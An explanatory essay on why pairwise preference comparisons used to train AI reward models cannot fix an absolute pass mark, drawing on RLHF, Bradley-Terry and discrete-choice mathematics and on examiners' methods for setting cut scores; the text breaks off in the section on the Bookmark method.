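# Absolute acceptability standards and relative rankings in training AI systems

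## Judging which is better and judging what is good enough

Companies train AI systems partly on judgments of the systems' answers, made by people and increasingly by other AI systems. These judges usually compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers of the kind they prefer. Such a comparison ranks the two answers but doesn't establish whether either is good enough to give to a user. Similarly, a teacher who knows that one student outscored another still has to decide whether either should pass.

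In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. The chatbot produces two replies, A and B, and both give a figure high enough to injure someone who follows it. Reply A also advises the user to see a doctor if the pain lasts. A rater who has to choose between them would reasonably pick A, and the dataset would gain a row containing the question, the winner and the loser. If both replies had given the correct figure and differed only in the advice about the doctor, the rater would again pick A and the row would have the same form, so the label alone cannot distinguish the dangerous pair from the safe one.

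The rater's choice is a pairwise comparison, a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. A rating places a single response on a scale, such as 1 to 7. An acceptability label is a judgement of whether a single response meets a stated standard. If the standard is "gives a dose no higher than the approved limit", A and B both fail. A rating of 3 out of 7 is neither a pass nor a fail until someone sets a passing score, although it looks absolute because it concerns only one response.

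### Two ways of reading a score

Testing specialists call a test norm-referenced if a score takes its meaning from how others performed, and criterion-referenced if each score is interpreted against a description of what the student should be able to do. ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), by the educational testing specialist James Popham, describes how the psychologist Robert Glaser came to the second approach. During the Second World War, Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing each one with earlier trainees, which suited a service with a limited number of places to fill. After the war he worked on programmed instruction, in which developers revised teaching materials until nearly every student mastered them. Almost everyone then scored near the top, so ranking the students was of little use, and in 1963 Glaser proposed criterion-referenced measurement instead.

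Popham illustrates criterion-referenced and norm-referenced interpretations with a test that samples a list of 250 hard-to-spell words. If a student gets 90 per cent right, the criterion-referenced interpretation is that the student can spell about nine in ten of the words on the list. The norm-referenced interpretation compares the student with others, so the same score might be at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on who else took the test. Popham insists that the two terms describe interpretations, not tests, because a school district can draw up percentile tables for a test it built to measure mastery.

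A pairwise comparison is a norm-referenced judgement in which the norm group is one other response. One of the two wins unless the rater declares a tie. In a criterion-referenced judgement, the proportion that passes can vary, as ETS's *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* points out, so all the responses could pass or all could fail.

The word "criterion" has been ambiguous from the start. Livingston (1980) notes in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing* that Glaser tied the new measures both to an "absolute standard of quality" and to descriptions of behaviour at every point along a scale of achievement. Later writers leaned towards one or the other. According to Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, many came to think the criterion was the pass mark, whereas Glaser had meant the described behaviour that gives a score its meaning. Glass blames much of this confusion on Popham's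 early writing, and Popham concedes in his ASCD article that his influential 1969 paper with a colleague left the matter unclear.

The quarrel matters because a description of adequate performance and a number on a scale are different things. In *Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek adopts the measurement specialist Michael Kane's distinction between the performance standard, which is the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose, and the passing score, or cut score, which is the point on the test's scale that represents that level. A score without a description of the performance it represents specifies very little. Glass gives the example of two items from one reading test, both meant to check whether second-graders can recognise the letters "ir" in a word. In the national sample, 56 per cent got the first item right and 88 per cent the second. A passing score of eight out of ten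 would therefore be much harder to reach on a test made of items like the first than on one made of items like the second.

A rubric partly supplies the description. In work on AI, a rubric is usually a written list of criteria, each of which a response meets or fails. The criteria for the painkiller question might be that the reply states the correct maximum, names people who should take less, and explains when to see a doctor. Reply A meets one of the three criteria and reply B meets none, so A wins on the rubric as well. To turn the list into a standard that A fails, someone must also decide that no reply with the wrong maximum passes.

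### From preferences to a trained model

The standard method for learning from comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used some 13,000 prompts.
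2. For another 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the models. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. From these the team trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the rejected one, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the gap between two scores into a probability of preference, sets how hard it pushes.
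3. The language model then answered some 31,000 fresh prompts with no human in the loop. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from where it stood after the first stage.

In the painkiller case, the second stage trains the reward model to score A above B. The training objective is the same whether A gets 5 and B gets 4 or A gets −4 and B gets −5. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore warns against reading a raw reward score as an absolute measure of worth. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, so they shifted all the scores until the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. This gives the scale a reference point but not a pass mark, since some of the contractors' answers normally fall below the average, and a contractor's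 answer can itself be wrong.

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and use the reward model when the system answers a prompt. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates N responses, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. If N is 16 and all 16 responses overstate the safe dose, the system still returns the highest-scoring one, and the user receives an overstated dose.

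Some newer methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Zhao derives from the same mathematics, trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes all such preference training as one stage in a longer sequence that also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He says the preference stage works mostly on style and on subtle tastes that are hard to quantify, neither of which covers an error such as a wrong dose.

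### Why comparisons became the usual form of feedback

The choice between these two kinds of judgment goes back to problems where nobody could write down what a good result was. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips but had no formula for a backflip. They watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and marked the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. For other tasks, the team hired contractors, who typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair.

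Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people's comparisons were far more consistent than their absolute scores. A rater who gives scores has to remember a standard from one item to the next, as *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues for conversations with chatbots, while a rater who compares needs only the two items on the screen. One rater may give reply A a 2 and another may give it a 4, yet both may agree that it is better than reply B. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, comparisons also fit simple probability models of choice, and the usual training objective does not need absolute labels.

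There was also mixed evidence that comparisons improve learning. Christiano and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons and on numerical scores. Comparisons worked much better for the simulated robots, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale, but neither format was consistently better on Atari video games. Both kinds of label came from each task's true reward function, so the experiment tested what a network can learn from and doesn't show what people find easy.

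The case for comparisons is less settled than their popularity suggests. A rater has to take in two items to compare them, which takes little effort with two-second clips but more with two long medical answers. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) describes ratings as quick to give and still the default in most applications that collect feedback. It also identifies a setting where combining ratings and comparisons gives more accurate results than using either alone on the same budget.

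Comparisons also don't record whether either option is good enough, and letting raters mark ties doesn't fix this. In Christiano and colleagues' study, raters could mark two clips as equally good, which the team recorded as an even split, or as impossible to compare, in which case the team dropped the pair from the data. Two equally bad clips were therefore recorded the same way as two equally excellent ones. This hardly mattered for backflips, since anyone could watch the final video and see whether the robot landed on its foot.

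### Better without being good enough

A user who asks about painkillers is in a different position, because they can't tell from the answer that a dose is wrong. Suppose the developer releases a second version of the chatbot that adds a warning about alcohol, then a third that gives the same advice more clearly. Raters prefer each new version to the one before, so the win rate is good at every release, even though all three versions give the same dangerous dose.

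Ouyang and colleagues measured InstructGPT both against another model and against a fixed standard. Contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. When the team added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, the figure fell to 71 per cent, although InstructGPT itself had not changed. The team also measured how often the models invented information in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source. GPT-3 did so in 41 per cent of cases and the InstructGPT models in 21 per cent. InstructGPT had roughly halved GPT-3's error rate, but it would still have failed a rule against invention about one time in five. These models are long out of date, but a newer model could also clearly beat its predecessor and still often fail a fixed standard.

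More computation when answering does not necessarily help. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, argue that a reward model trained on comparisons can pick the least bad of several unacceptable responses without detecting that they are unacceptable. In their experiments, false acceptances (responses that pass despite falling below the standard) more than doubled as the number of responses sampled per prompt rose from 1 to 32.

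Comparisons still carry some information about standards. If a third reply, C, gives the correct dose and the rater knows what that dose is, C beats both A and B, and the reward model learns to favour it. Training on comparisons makes models more accurate by repeating this over many prompts. It fails when none of the replies is acceptable, or when the rater cannot recognise one that is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that raters sometimes reward a confident answer that is wrong. Acceptability labels address only the first problem, because a rater who does not know the maximum dose will mark reply A as acceptable just as readily as prefer it to B.

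### Labels, training rules and release bars

In disputes about relative and absolute judgement, people often conflate three questions: what labels raters should give, how the training rule uses those labels, and what the finished model must achieve before people rely on it. A developer can use a relative standard for one of these and an absolute standard for another.

Labels can include absolute judgements that training does not use. For example, raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset of comparisons, could declare that neither response was valid. According to Rho and Lee, the dataset's builders removed those cases before training, so the reward model never received this information. Rho and Lee keep it by treating rejection of every response as an outside option, and the reward model learns to score each response against that option. Another method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization,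 trains on single responses marked desirable or undesirable rather than on pairs, as Zhao explains.

A developer can also introduce a standard through a comparison, without a yes-or-no label. If a pharmacist writes a minimally adequate answer to the painkiller question and the developer includes it among the replies to be compared, a competent rater will prefer it to A, which places A below the standard. Whether such anchored comparisons can fully replace absolute labels is a harder question that depends partly on mathematics and partly on how people judge.

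Setting the standard for the finished model is another separate decision. Ouyang and colleagues trained on rankings, but for evaluation they also had contractors rate each output from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions, including whether it gave harmful advice. They prioritized helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The absolute questions were hard to frame. The team dropped an early label, "potentially harmful", because contractors had to guess too much about how someone would use the output, and replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a reply would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

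The developer of the painkiller chatbot could therefore train on comparisons alone, hire pharmacists to check every answer about doses, and hold back any version that exceeds a safe limit. Another developer could train on thousands of acceptability labels and then release the model because it beats last year's version.

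## What pairwise comparisons can and cannot identify

In statistics, data identify a quantity if, given unlimited data, only one value of it would fit. Comparisons between responses can identify how far apart the responses are on a reward model's scale, but a short algebraic proof shows that they cannot identify where on that scale acceptable responses begin.

### The constant that cancels

The Bradley-Terry model, as Lambert sets it out, gives each item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. If reply A has strength 3 and reply B has strength 1, the rater picks A three times in four. Reward models produce scores that can be negative, so they treat the strength as the exponential of the score. Writing a and b for the two scores:

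P(rater prefers A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(a) gives the right-hand form, which contains only the difference between the scores. Adding a constant c to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, because (a + c) − (b + c) = a − b. Zhao proves this for a constant that varies from prompt to prompt. This is the case that matters for chatbots, because each comparison normally involves a single prompt.

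Suppose one reward model gives replies A and B scores of −5 and −6, and another gives them 4 and 3. The difference is 1 in both cases, so both models predict that the rater will prefer A with probability 0.73. A developer who passed every reply scoring above zero would reject both replies under the first model and accept both under the second. More votes between A and B would not show which model to trust.

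Statisticians usually set the zero point of the scores by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, requires the scores to sum to zero. Both pairs of scores then become 0.5 and −0.5, and a positive score means only that an item is better than the average of the items compared.

The constant that pairwise comparisons leave undetermined doesn't matter for much of training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, proves that two reward functions lead to the same optimal language model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. This holds under the usual objective, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the starting model. Best-of-N sampling is also unaffected, because adding the same number to every response's score doesn't change which response scores highest.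 The constant matters when a developer wants the system to withhold bad answers, or wants to know for what share of prompts its answers are adequate.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Collecting more pairs makes the estimated differences more precise. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that if a chain of comparisons links all the responses, any scores that fit the choice probabilities exactly are unique up to one additive constant. If the responses fall into groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own constant. Raters usually compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt forms a separate group, and a dataset of 33,000 prompts leaves 33,000 unknown constants.

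Longer rankings have the same limitation. The usual extension of Bradley-Terry, the Plackett-Luce model, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of the scores of all the responses still available. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies the top and bottom of that fraction by exp(c), which cancels. The limitation doesn't depend on the exponentials. If a rater ranks five responses, the pass mark could lie above all of them, below all of them, or in any of the four gaps between them, and the ranking is consistent with all six positions.

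Raters can also report how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, had five people state what they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The amount was high (6.34) when one response explained common data structures and the other was a spreadsheet error message, and low (0.13) when two accurate definitions of "nuclear family" differed mainly in tone. Votes don't record how large an improvement is. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers one without dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm restricted to better-or-worse labels can always find the model the developer would like best overall, because the labels don't show which improvements matter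 most.

But they fit each price to the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels again. The prices set the scale's unit but not its zero point, just as Celsius and kelvin have units of the same size but different zeros. A rater might pay five dollars to replace reply B with reply A whether both overstate the dose or neither does, so the price doesn't show whether either reply is acceptable.

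An ordinary tie has a similar gap. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, adapt two formulas from the statistics of the 1960s and 1970s. One, due to Rao and Kupper, assumes that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is too small to notice. The other, due to Davidson, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. With Davidson's formula, set so that equally good items tie half the time, and with d for the difference in scores:

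P(tie) = 2 / (2 + exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2))

Two responses scored −5 and −6 would tie 47 per cent of the time, as would two responses scored 4 and 3. Training on a tie moves the two scores closer together, but not towards any fixed point. A vote that "both are bad" is a different kind of label, because the voter is judging each response against a standard.

A developer also cannot create acceptability labels by splitting the pairs into individual responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, train a classifier on individual responses, marking each winner as positive and each loser as negative. The classifier's output for a response estimates its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, not the probability that it is acceptable. Reply A would score well if most of its opponents resembled reply B.

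Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, derive a related result for Bradley-Terry scores. If the winning and losing responses to a prompt come from two independent sources, the comparisons fit a score equal to the logarithm of the ratio of a response's frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers. A response scores zero if it is equally common in both groups. This zero point depends on the pool of responses and would shift if the developer replaced the pool with a better one.

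### Letting the rater reject everything

To fix the constant, someone has to compare the responses with something whose value doesn't depend on theirs. Rho and Lee use the outside option of rejecting every response. Their mathematics comes from discrete choice theory, which economists use to study decisions such as whether to drive, walk or take the bus. It builds on Daniel McFadden's conditional logit model, which takes its name from his working paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). The derivation has four steps.

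1. Each response i has an underlying value v(i) for the rater, and so does rejecting everything, whose value is v(0).
2. The rater perceives each value with some error and picks whichever option seems best. The model assumes that the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve on which the chance of an error below t is exp(−exp(−t)).
3. If option i seems to be worth u, the chance that a rival j seems to be worth less is exp(−exp(v(j) − u)). Multiplying these chances over all the rivals and averaging over the possible values of u gives P(i) = exp(v(i)) / sum of exp(v(j)), where the sum includes the rejection option.
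4. Define each response's score as s(i) = v(i) − v(0). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(v(0)) turns the rejection term into exp(0), which is 1.

The result is a pair of formulas, in which the sum now covers only the responses:

P(rater picks i) = exp(s(i)) / (1 + sum of exp(s(j)))

P(rater rejects all) = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(s(j)))

Dividing the probability of picking response i by the probability of rejecting every response gives exp(s(i)), so a response's score is the logarithm of its odds of being picked over rejection. Rejection has score 0. If there are only two responses and the rater can't reject both, step 3 gives the Bradley-Terry formula. When the rater can reject them all, adding the same constant to every response's score changes how often that happens, so the data can show that the constant is wrong.

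Here is what the formulas predict for two pairs of scores, each with a difference of 1:

| Scores of A and B | Rater picks A | Rater picks B | Rater rejects both | A's share when the rater picks one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −2 | 24% | 9% | 67% | 73% |
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

An ordinary comparison would capture only the last column, which is the same in both rows even though their rejection rates differ.

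When a rater rejects both replies, we learn that both are unacceptable. Picking A shows only that A is acceptable, since B might be acceptable too. Rho and Lee follow this logic when they turn choices into test data. They record two failures when a rater rejects both responses, but when the rater chooses one, they record a single pass and leave the other response unlabeled.

### Whose bar the rejections measure

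In this model, a response scores 0 if raters shown it alone would accept it half the time, so the score depends on the raters as well as the response. Suppose the two rows of the table describe a strict rater and a lenient one who judge the same two replies. They agree about which reply is better and by how much, and differ only in how much they value rejection. A developer who sees the strict rater's 67 per cent can't tell whether the replies are poor or the rater is demanding, unless the rater has also judged some replies of known quality.

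The acceptability threshold also varies with the prompt. Rho and Lee model the value of rejection as a context-dependent threshold, which they expect to be higher for a factual question than for a creative one. They estimate each response's distance from the threshold, but not the threshold itself. If an answer about painkillers and a limerick both score 1, they are therefore the same distance above two different, unknown thresholds.

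A reply can fail a written standard even when most raters accept it. Suppose the standard is "gives a dose no higher than the approved limit", and reply A gives a higher dose. If six raters in ten don't know the limit and accept A, while the other four reject it, A's score is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, which counts as a pass even though A fails the standard. Rejections can stand in for the standard only if the raters know it, can tell whether a reply meets it, and apply it instead of their own taste.

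People also opt out for reasons unrelated to quality. *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit* (2020) treats opting out as, in part, a way to avoid or postpone a choice. A rater who can't decide between two excellent replies might reject both, which would lower both scores in the model. Raters may also differ in what they take "reject" to mean. One may imagine that the user then gets no answer, and another that the user is referred to a pharmacist. *Random Utility with Aggregation* (2025) warns economists against bundling alternatives of very different desirability into a single outside option. In its simulations, careless bundling often distorted the estimated values enough to reverse the order of preference. Telling raters exactly what happens after a rejection would remove some of this ambiguity.

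Routine data cleaning can shift the zero point that separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Suppose raters reject every response in half of all cases, and the developer discards half of those cases to balance the dataset. Every response's score then rises by log 2, or about 0.7, according to a formula that Rho and Lee take from the econometricians Manski and Lerman. A response that should score −0.5 now scores 0.2 and passes, even though the raters' judgments are the same. Rankings within a prompt don't change, so checking them would not reveal the error. Rho and Lee therefore advise against rebalancing, and suggest treating a high rejection rate as evidence that the language model needs improvement.

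The derivation also assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the ratio between the chances of choosing any two options stays the same whatever other options are available. Stata's *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation* illustrates this with commuters who are twice as likely to drive as to walk. If a new bus service attracts a quarter of them, the model predicts that half will drive and a quarter will walk, keeping the ratio at two to one. In reality, the bus might attract mostly people who used to walk. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, call the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and propose a model that doesn't need it.

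For acceptability the assumption can fail badly. If reply A has a score of −1 and raters see it alone, the formula predicts that they reject it 73 per cent of the time. If they also see nine paraphrases of A, with the same overdose and the same score, the predicted rate of rejecting all ten falls to 21 per cent, because the model treats a rater's reactions to the paraphrases as independent. But a pharmacist who spots the overdose once will reject all ten. Rho and Lee call the assumption a "tolerable approximation" when the prompt is fixed and rejection is available, and accept that tasks with correlated alternatives need a richer model. Responses sampled from one language model often share mistakes, so this caveat often applies. Showing raters one or two responses at a time would limit the error.

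### Anchors inside the comparison

A developer can keep ordinary comparisons and fix the undetermined constant in the scores with an anchor, an item of known standing that raters compare with the others. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defines a response as good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Its method subtracts the reference's score from the response's score, which cancels any constant attached to the prompt. The difference determines the probability that the response beats the reference.

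Comparing responses with a reference response makes it possible to require several qualities at once. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Another beats it with probability 0.45 on one property and 0.99 on the other. Adding each response's score differences from the reference gives both the same total, because a high score on one property offsets a low score on the other. If the judgements are independent, the first response has an 81 per cent probability of beating the reference on both properties, and the second has a 45 per cent probability.

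How well the anchor indicates acceptability depends on how it was chosen. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and set the reference at the 85th percentile of those responses' scores. This bar is norm-referenced, so if all 64 responses overstate the dose, a reply can score above it and still overstate the dose. A pharmacist's minimally adequate answer would be a criterion-referenced anchor, because it is based on the approved limit, which does not change with the model.

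That anchor works only if the pharmacist is right and the certified answer is close to the threshold of acceptability. If the answer is excellent, a reply that beats it is presumably acceptable, but a reply that loses to it may or may not be. The rater also has to judge on the right criterion. A rater asked which reply is better overall might prefer a clear, friendly reply that recommends an overdose to a terse one with the correct dose. The developer can instead ask which reply better meets the standard, but then the rater needs much the same knowledge as someone giving acceptability labels. The anchor still saves expert time, because the pharmacist certifies only one answer per prompt and other people or models can make the comparisons.

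For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. A refusal is convenient because a developer can use it with any prompt without consulting an expert, but it is a suitable reference only if refusing is itself barely acceptable. That is plausible for the painkiller question, at least if the refusal directs the user to a pharmacist, and a reply that raters like less than the refusal is probably worse than no reply. Refusing to convert miles to kilometres is a failure, so a preference for another reply is little evidence that the reply is acceptable. Wang and colleagues didn't use canned refusals to judge helpfulness. Raters who dislike refusals in general would also prefer some harmful replies to them, and those replies would then wrongly count as acceptable.

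Comparing responses to different prompts is another way to address the problem, and Sun and colleagues point out that the theory allows it. If raters compare a reply about painkillers with a reply about tax returns, the two prompts no longer have separate constants, and with enough such links a whole dataset could share one. Sun and colleagues recommend the practice mainly because it should reduce errors, since responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to spot. They calculate that if quality is normally distributed, raters of a certain skill label 67 per cent of pairs correctly, and 78 per cent if the variance in quality is four times as large.

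Comparing responses to different prompts assumes that quality has one scale across all prompts. It isn't obvious what a rater means by calling a limerick better than a correct answer about a drug dose, and the vote might reflect which topic seems more important. Even if the comparisons link every prompt, they can't determine a constant added to every score. A single anchor could in principle fix that constant for every prompt, but any error in the anchor would shift every pass mark.

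None of these anchors helps with a fault that raters can't see. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the relevant difference is hidden. In his model, the log-odds of a vote equal the true difference in value multiplied by the rater's attention, plus a term for habits such as favouring a familiar format. Raters who don't check doses might split evenly between reply A and the pharmacist's answer, and the fitted scores would then place A at the bar. When attention is low, halving it multiplies the number of labels a developer needs to learn which response is better by about four. If raters ignore the dose entirely, no number of labels is enough. Xing also proves that votes alone can't separate value, attention and habit, so training a larger reward model on the same votes wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

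### What the proof leaves to experiment

The shift-invariance proof shows that different zero points fit a set of comparisons equally well, so the comparisons can't single one out. But a trained reward model's scores depend on more than the comparisons. The model is usually a language model already trained on a great deal of text, and it scores all prompts with the same network.

This could give its scores some absolute meaning. Suppose the training pairs for hundreds of other medicines each contained a correct dose and an excessive one, and raters chose the correct one. The network may learn to recognise an excessive dose and deduct several points for it. It would then give replies A and B low scores, even though no rater ever compared either with a correct answer. In a theoretical analysis, Sun and colleagues assume that one smooth function of a response's features determines its true reward,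 and prove that a suitable network trained on enough comparisons recovers that function up to an additive constant. If the assumption holds across prompts and the comparisons connect those prompts, only the constant remains unknown, and a modest set of labelled examples could determine it.

But training on same-prompt pairs doesn't push the network towards this solution. Another network could make the same deductions and also add 3 points to every reply about medicines, perhaps because those prompts share some vocabulary. It would fit every same-prompt comparison equally well and might pass both A and B. Which network a developer gets depends on the architecture, the starting model and the details of training, and the proof covers none of these.

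A developer can find out by experiment whether a single cutoff on a particular reward model's scale separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones across prompts. Experts would label replies to many prompts as acceptable or unacceptable, and the developer would compare those labels with the reward scores. Rho and Lee's experiment with an outside option is a related test, but it used simulated choices. Only experiments with people can show whether raters' rejections stay stable from week to week and match a written standard.

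Reward models are usually checked by how often they pick the winner in new same-prompt pairs, but this accuracy does not measure whether a single pass mark works across prompts. If a developer added a different random number to each prompt's scores, any common pass mark would be ruined, but the accuracy would stay the same.

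## How examiners set a passing score

Exam scores, like reward scores, show who did better but not how well a candidate must do to pass. Examiners once set the pass mark by ranking candidates. Cizek gives the example of a professional exam with its pass mark one standard deviation below the group's average. If the scores follow a bell curve, that rule fails about 16 per cent of candidates, however strong or weak the group is. In 1954 Leo Nedelsky proposed starting from the instructor's judgement of adequate achievement, and he called the result an absolute standard. Most later methods follow his approach. A panel of qualified people pictures a borderline candidate, who is only just good enough to pass, and estimates what score that person would get.

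### From a purpose to a number

Examiners call the process of setting a passing score standard setting. Zieky and Perie describe the usual process for school tests in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, and licensing bodies do much the same.

Policymakers begin by writing down which decisions the score will be used to make, how people make those decisions now, and what will happen to candidates who fail. Sometimes this shows that they don't need a passing score. Zieky and Perie point out that if passing someone who deserves to fail does no harm, the best policy is to pass everyone.

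The policymakers then choose the levels, which may be just "pass" and "fail", and teachers describe what someone at each level can do. In the US National Assessment of Educational Progress, a fourth-grader with basic reading skills understands the overall meaning of a text and makes simple inferences. A proficient one can also draw conclusions from it. Three levels in each of two subjects and six grades require 36 descriptions. Teachers have to finish the descriptions before anyone sets a score, because the score is supposed to represent what they describe.

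The panel concentrates on the boundary between two levels, so its judges need to agree on what the weakest pupil who still deserves to pass can and can't do. Considering a typical proficient pupil helps little, since that pupil would pass with any sensible cutoff.

Zieky and Perie recommend panels of 10 to 15 judges who know both the subject and the people taking the test. The organisers explain the method, let the judges practise on sample questions and check that they have understood. This takes a lot of time. Twelve panels of 13 judges, each meeting for two days, would need 312 days from the judges and another 96 from the staff.

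Judges normally work in rounds, first judging alone. They then discuss their judgements, often after seeing how real candidates did on each question and what share would fail at the panel's provisional score, and judge again. Some people object that an absolute standard shouldn't depend on such data. Zieky and Perie reply that every cut score ultimately depends on what judges think people can do, which is why no school requires pupils to run a mile in three minutes.

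The panel recommends a score. Policymakers adopt it and may change it, because they have to decide which mistakes matter more. Raising the score means that fewer people pass who should fail, but more people fail who should pass. For airline pilots, wrongly passing someone is clearly worse. In schools people disagree, and Zieky and Perie call the choice "a matter of values, not of empirical truth". They advise the organisers to document everything thoroughly enough for someone to reconstruct and defend it long after the participants have forgotten the details. After a round of testing with the new score, the organisers should check whether the results make sense.

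### Judging the questions

Nedelsky's own method works only for multiple-choice tests. For each question, judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong, and assume that the candidate guesses among the rest. The passing score is the sum of the candidate's chances of answering each question correctly. For example, if a test has 50 five-option questions and the candidate can rule out two options on each, the chance of a correct answer is one in three. The total is just under 17, so a candidate needs 17 to pass.

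A judge using Nedelsky's method can't rate a borderline candidate's chance of answering a question correctly at anything between 50 and 100 per cent. If the real chance is 80 per cent, the judge has to choose one or the other. Cizek cites the measurement specialist Lorrie Shepard's suggestion that judges are reluctant to choose 100 per cent, which would explain why the method often produces lower passing scores than others do.

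William Angoff's method of 1971 removes this restriction and works with other kinds of question. Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, recounts that Angoff first suggested asking whether a minimally competent person would answer each question correctly, yes or no. He put a variation in a footnote, and the footnote became one of the most widely used methods in testing. Judges imagine 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would get each question right. Here are invented estimates from three judges for a five-question test:

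| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Expected score out of 5 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

Each judge's expected score is the sum of that judge's column, and the panel's cut score is the average of the three sums, 3.2. Since nobody can score 3.2, the examiners have to choose between 3 and 4. Cizek advises rounding up, but on a test this short that would fail many of the borderline candidates the judges had in mind. Rounding would make little difference on a test of 100 questions.

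The standard error estimates how much the average would vary if the examiners drew new panels of three from the same pool of judges. The three totals have a standard deviation of 0.4, and dividing by the square root of the number of judges gives 0.4/√3, or about 0.23. Ricker equates the standard error with the standard deviation, but the standard deviation measures how much individual judges differ. With only three judges, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2.2 to 4.2, which is two marks wide on a five-mark test, and a larger panel would narrow it.

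Discussion also reduces the calculated standard error. Suppose that in a second round judge B moves up to 3.0 and judge C moves down to 3.4. The average is still 3.2, but the standard error falls by half, to 0.12. Ricker cites an objection by MacCann and Stanley that the formula assumes independent judges, and judges who have just talked to each other aren't independent. Ricker adds that if discussion and data produce the agreement, the final ratings may no longer reflect what each judge expects of a candidate. The smaller standard error shows that the judges converged, which can happen because one of them is persuasive.

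Robert Ebel's method takes account of how much each question matters. Judges sort the questions by difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and by relevance (essential, important, acceptable or questionable), then decide what share of each category a borderline candidate should get right. In an example that Cizek adapts from Ebel, five judges sort 100 questions, making 500 classifications. They choose "essential and easy" 94 times and expect a borderline candidate to get all of those questions right. They choose "important and medium" 153 times and expect 70 per cent. The weighted average across categories is 75.26 per cent, so a candidate needs 76 correct answers to pass. The sorting can also expose faults in the test. In this example, the judges chose "questionable" in 22 of the 500 classifications.

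In the Bookmark method, examiners use real results to arrange the questions from easiest to hardest. Each judge goes through them in order and places a bookmark at the last question that a borderline candidate would have a good chance of answering, usually two in three. Converting the bookmark into a score requires a model of how ability and difficulty produce right answers. The simplest is the Rasch model:

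P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

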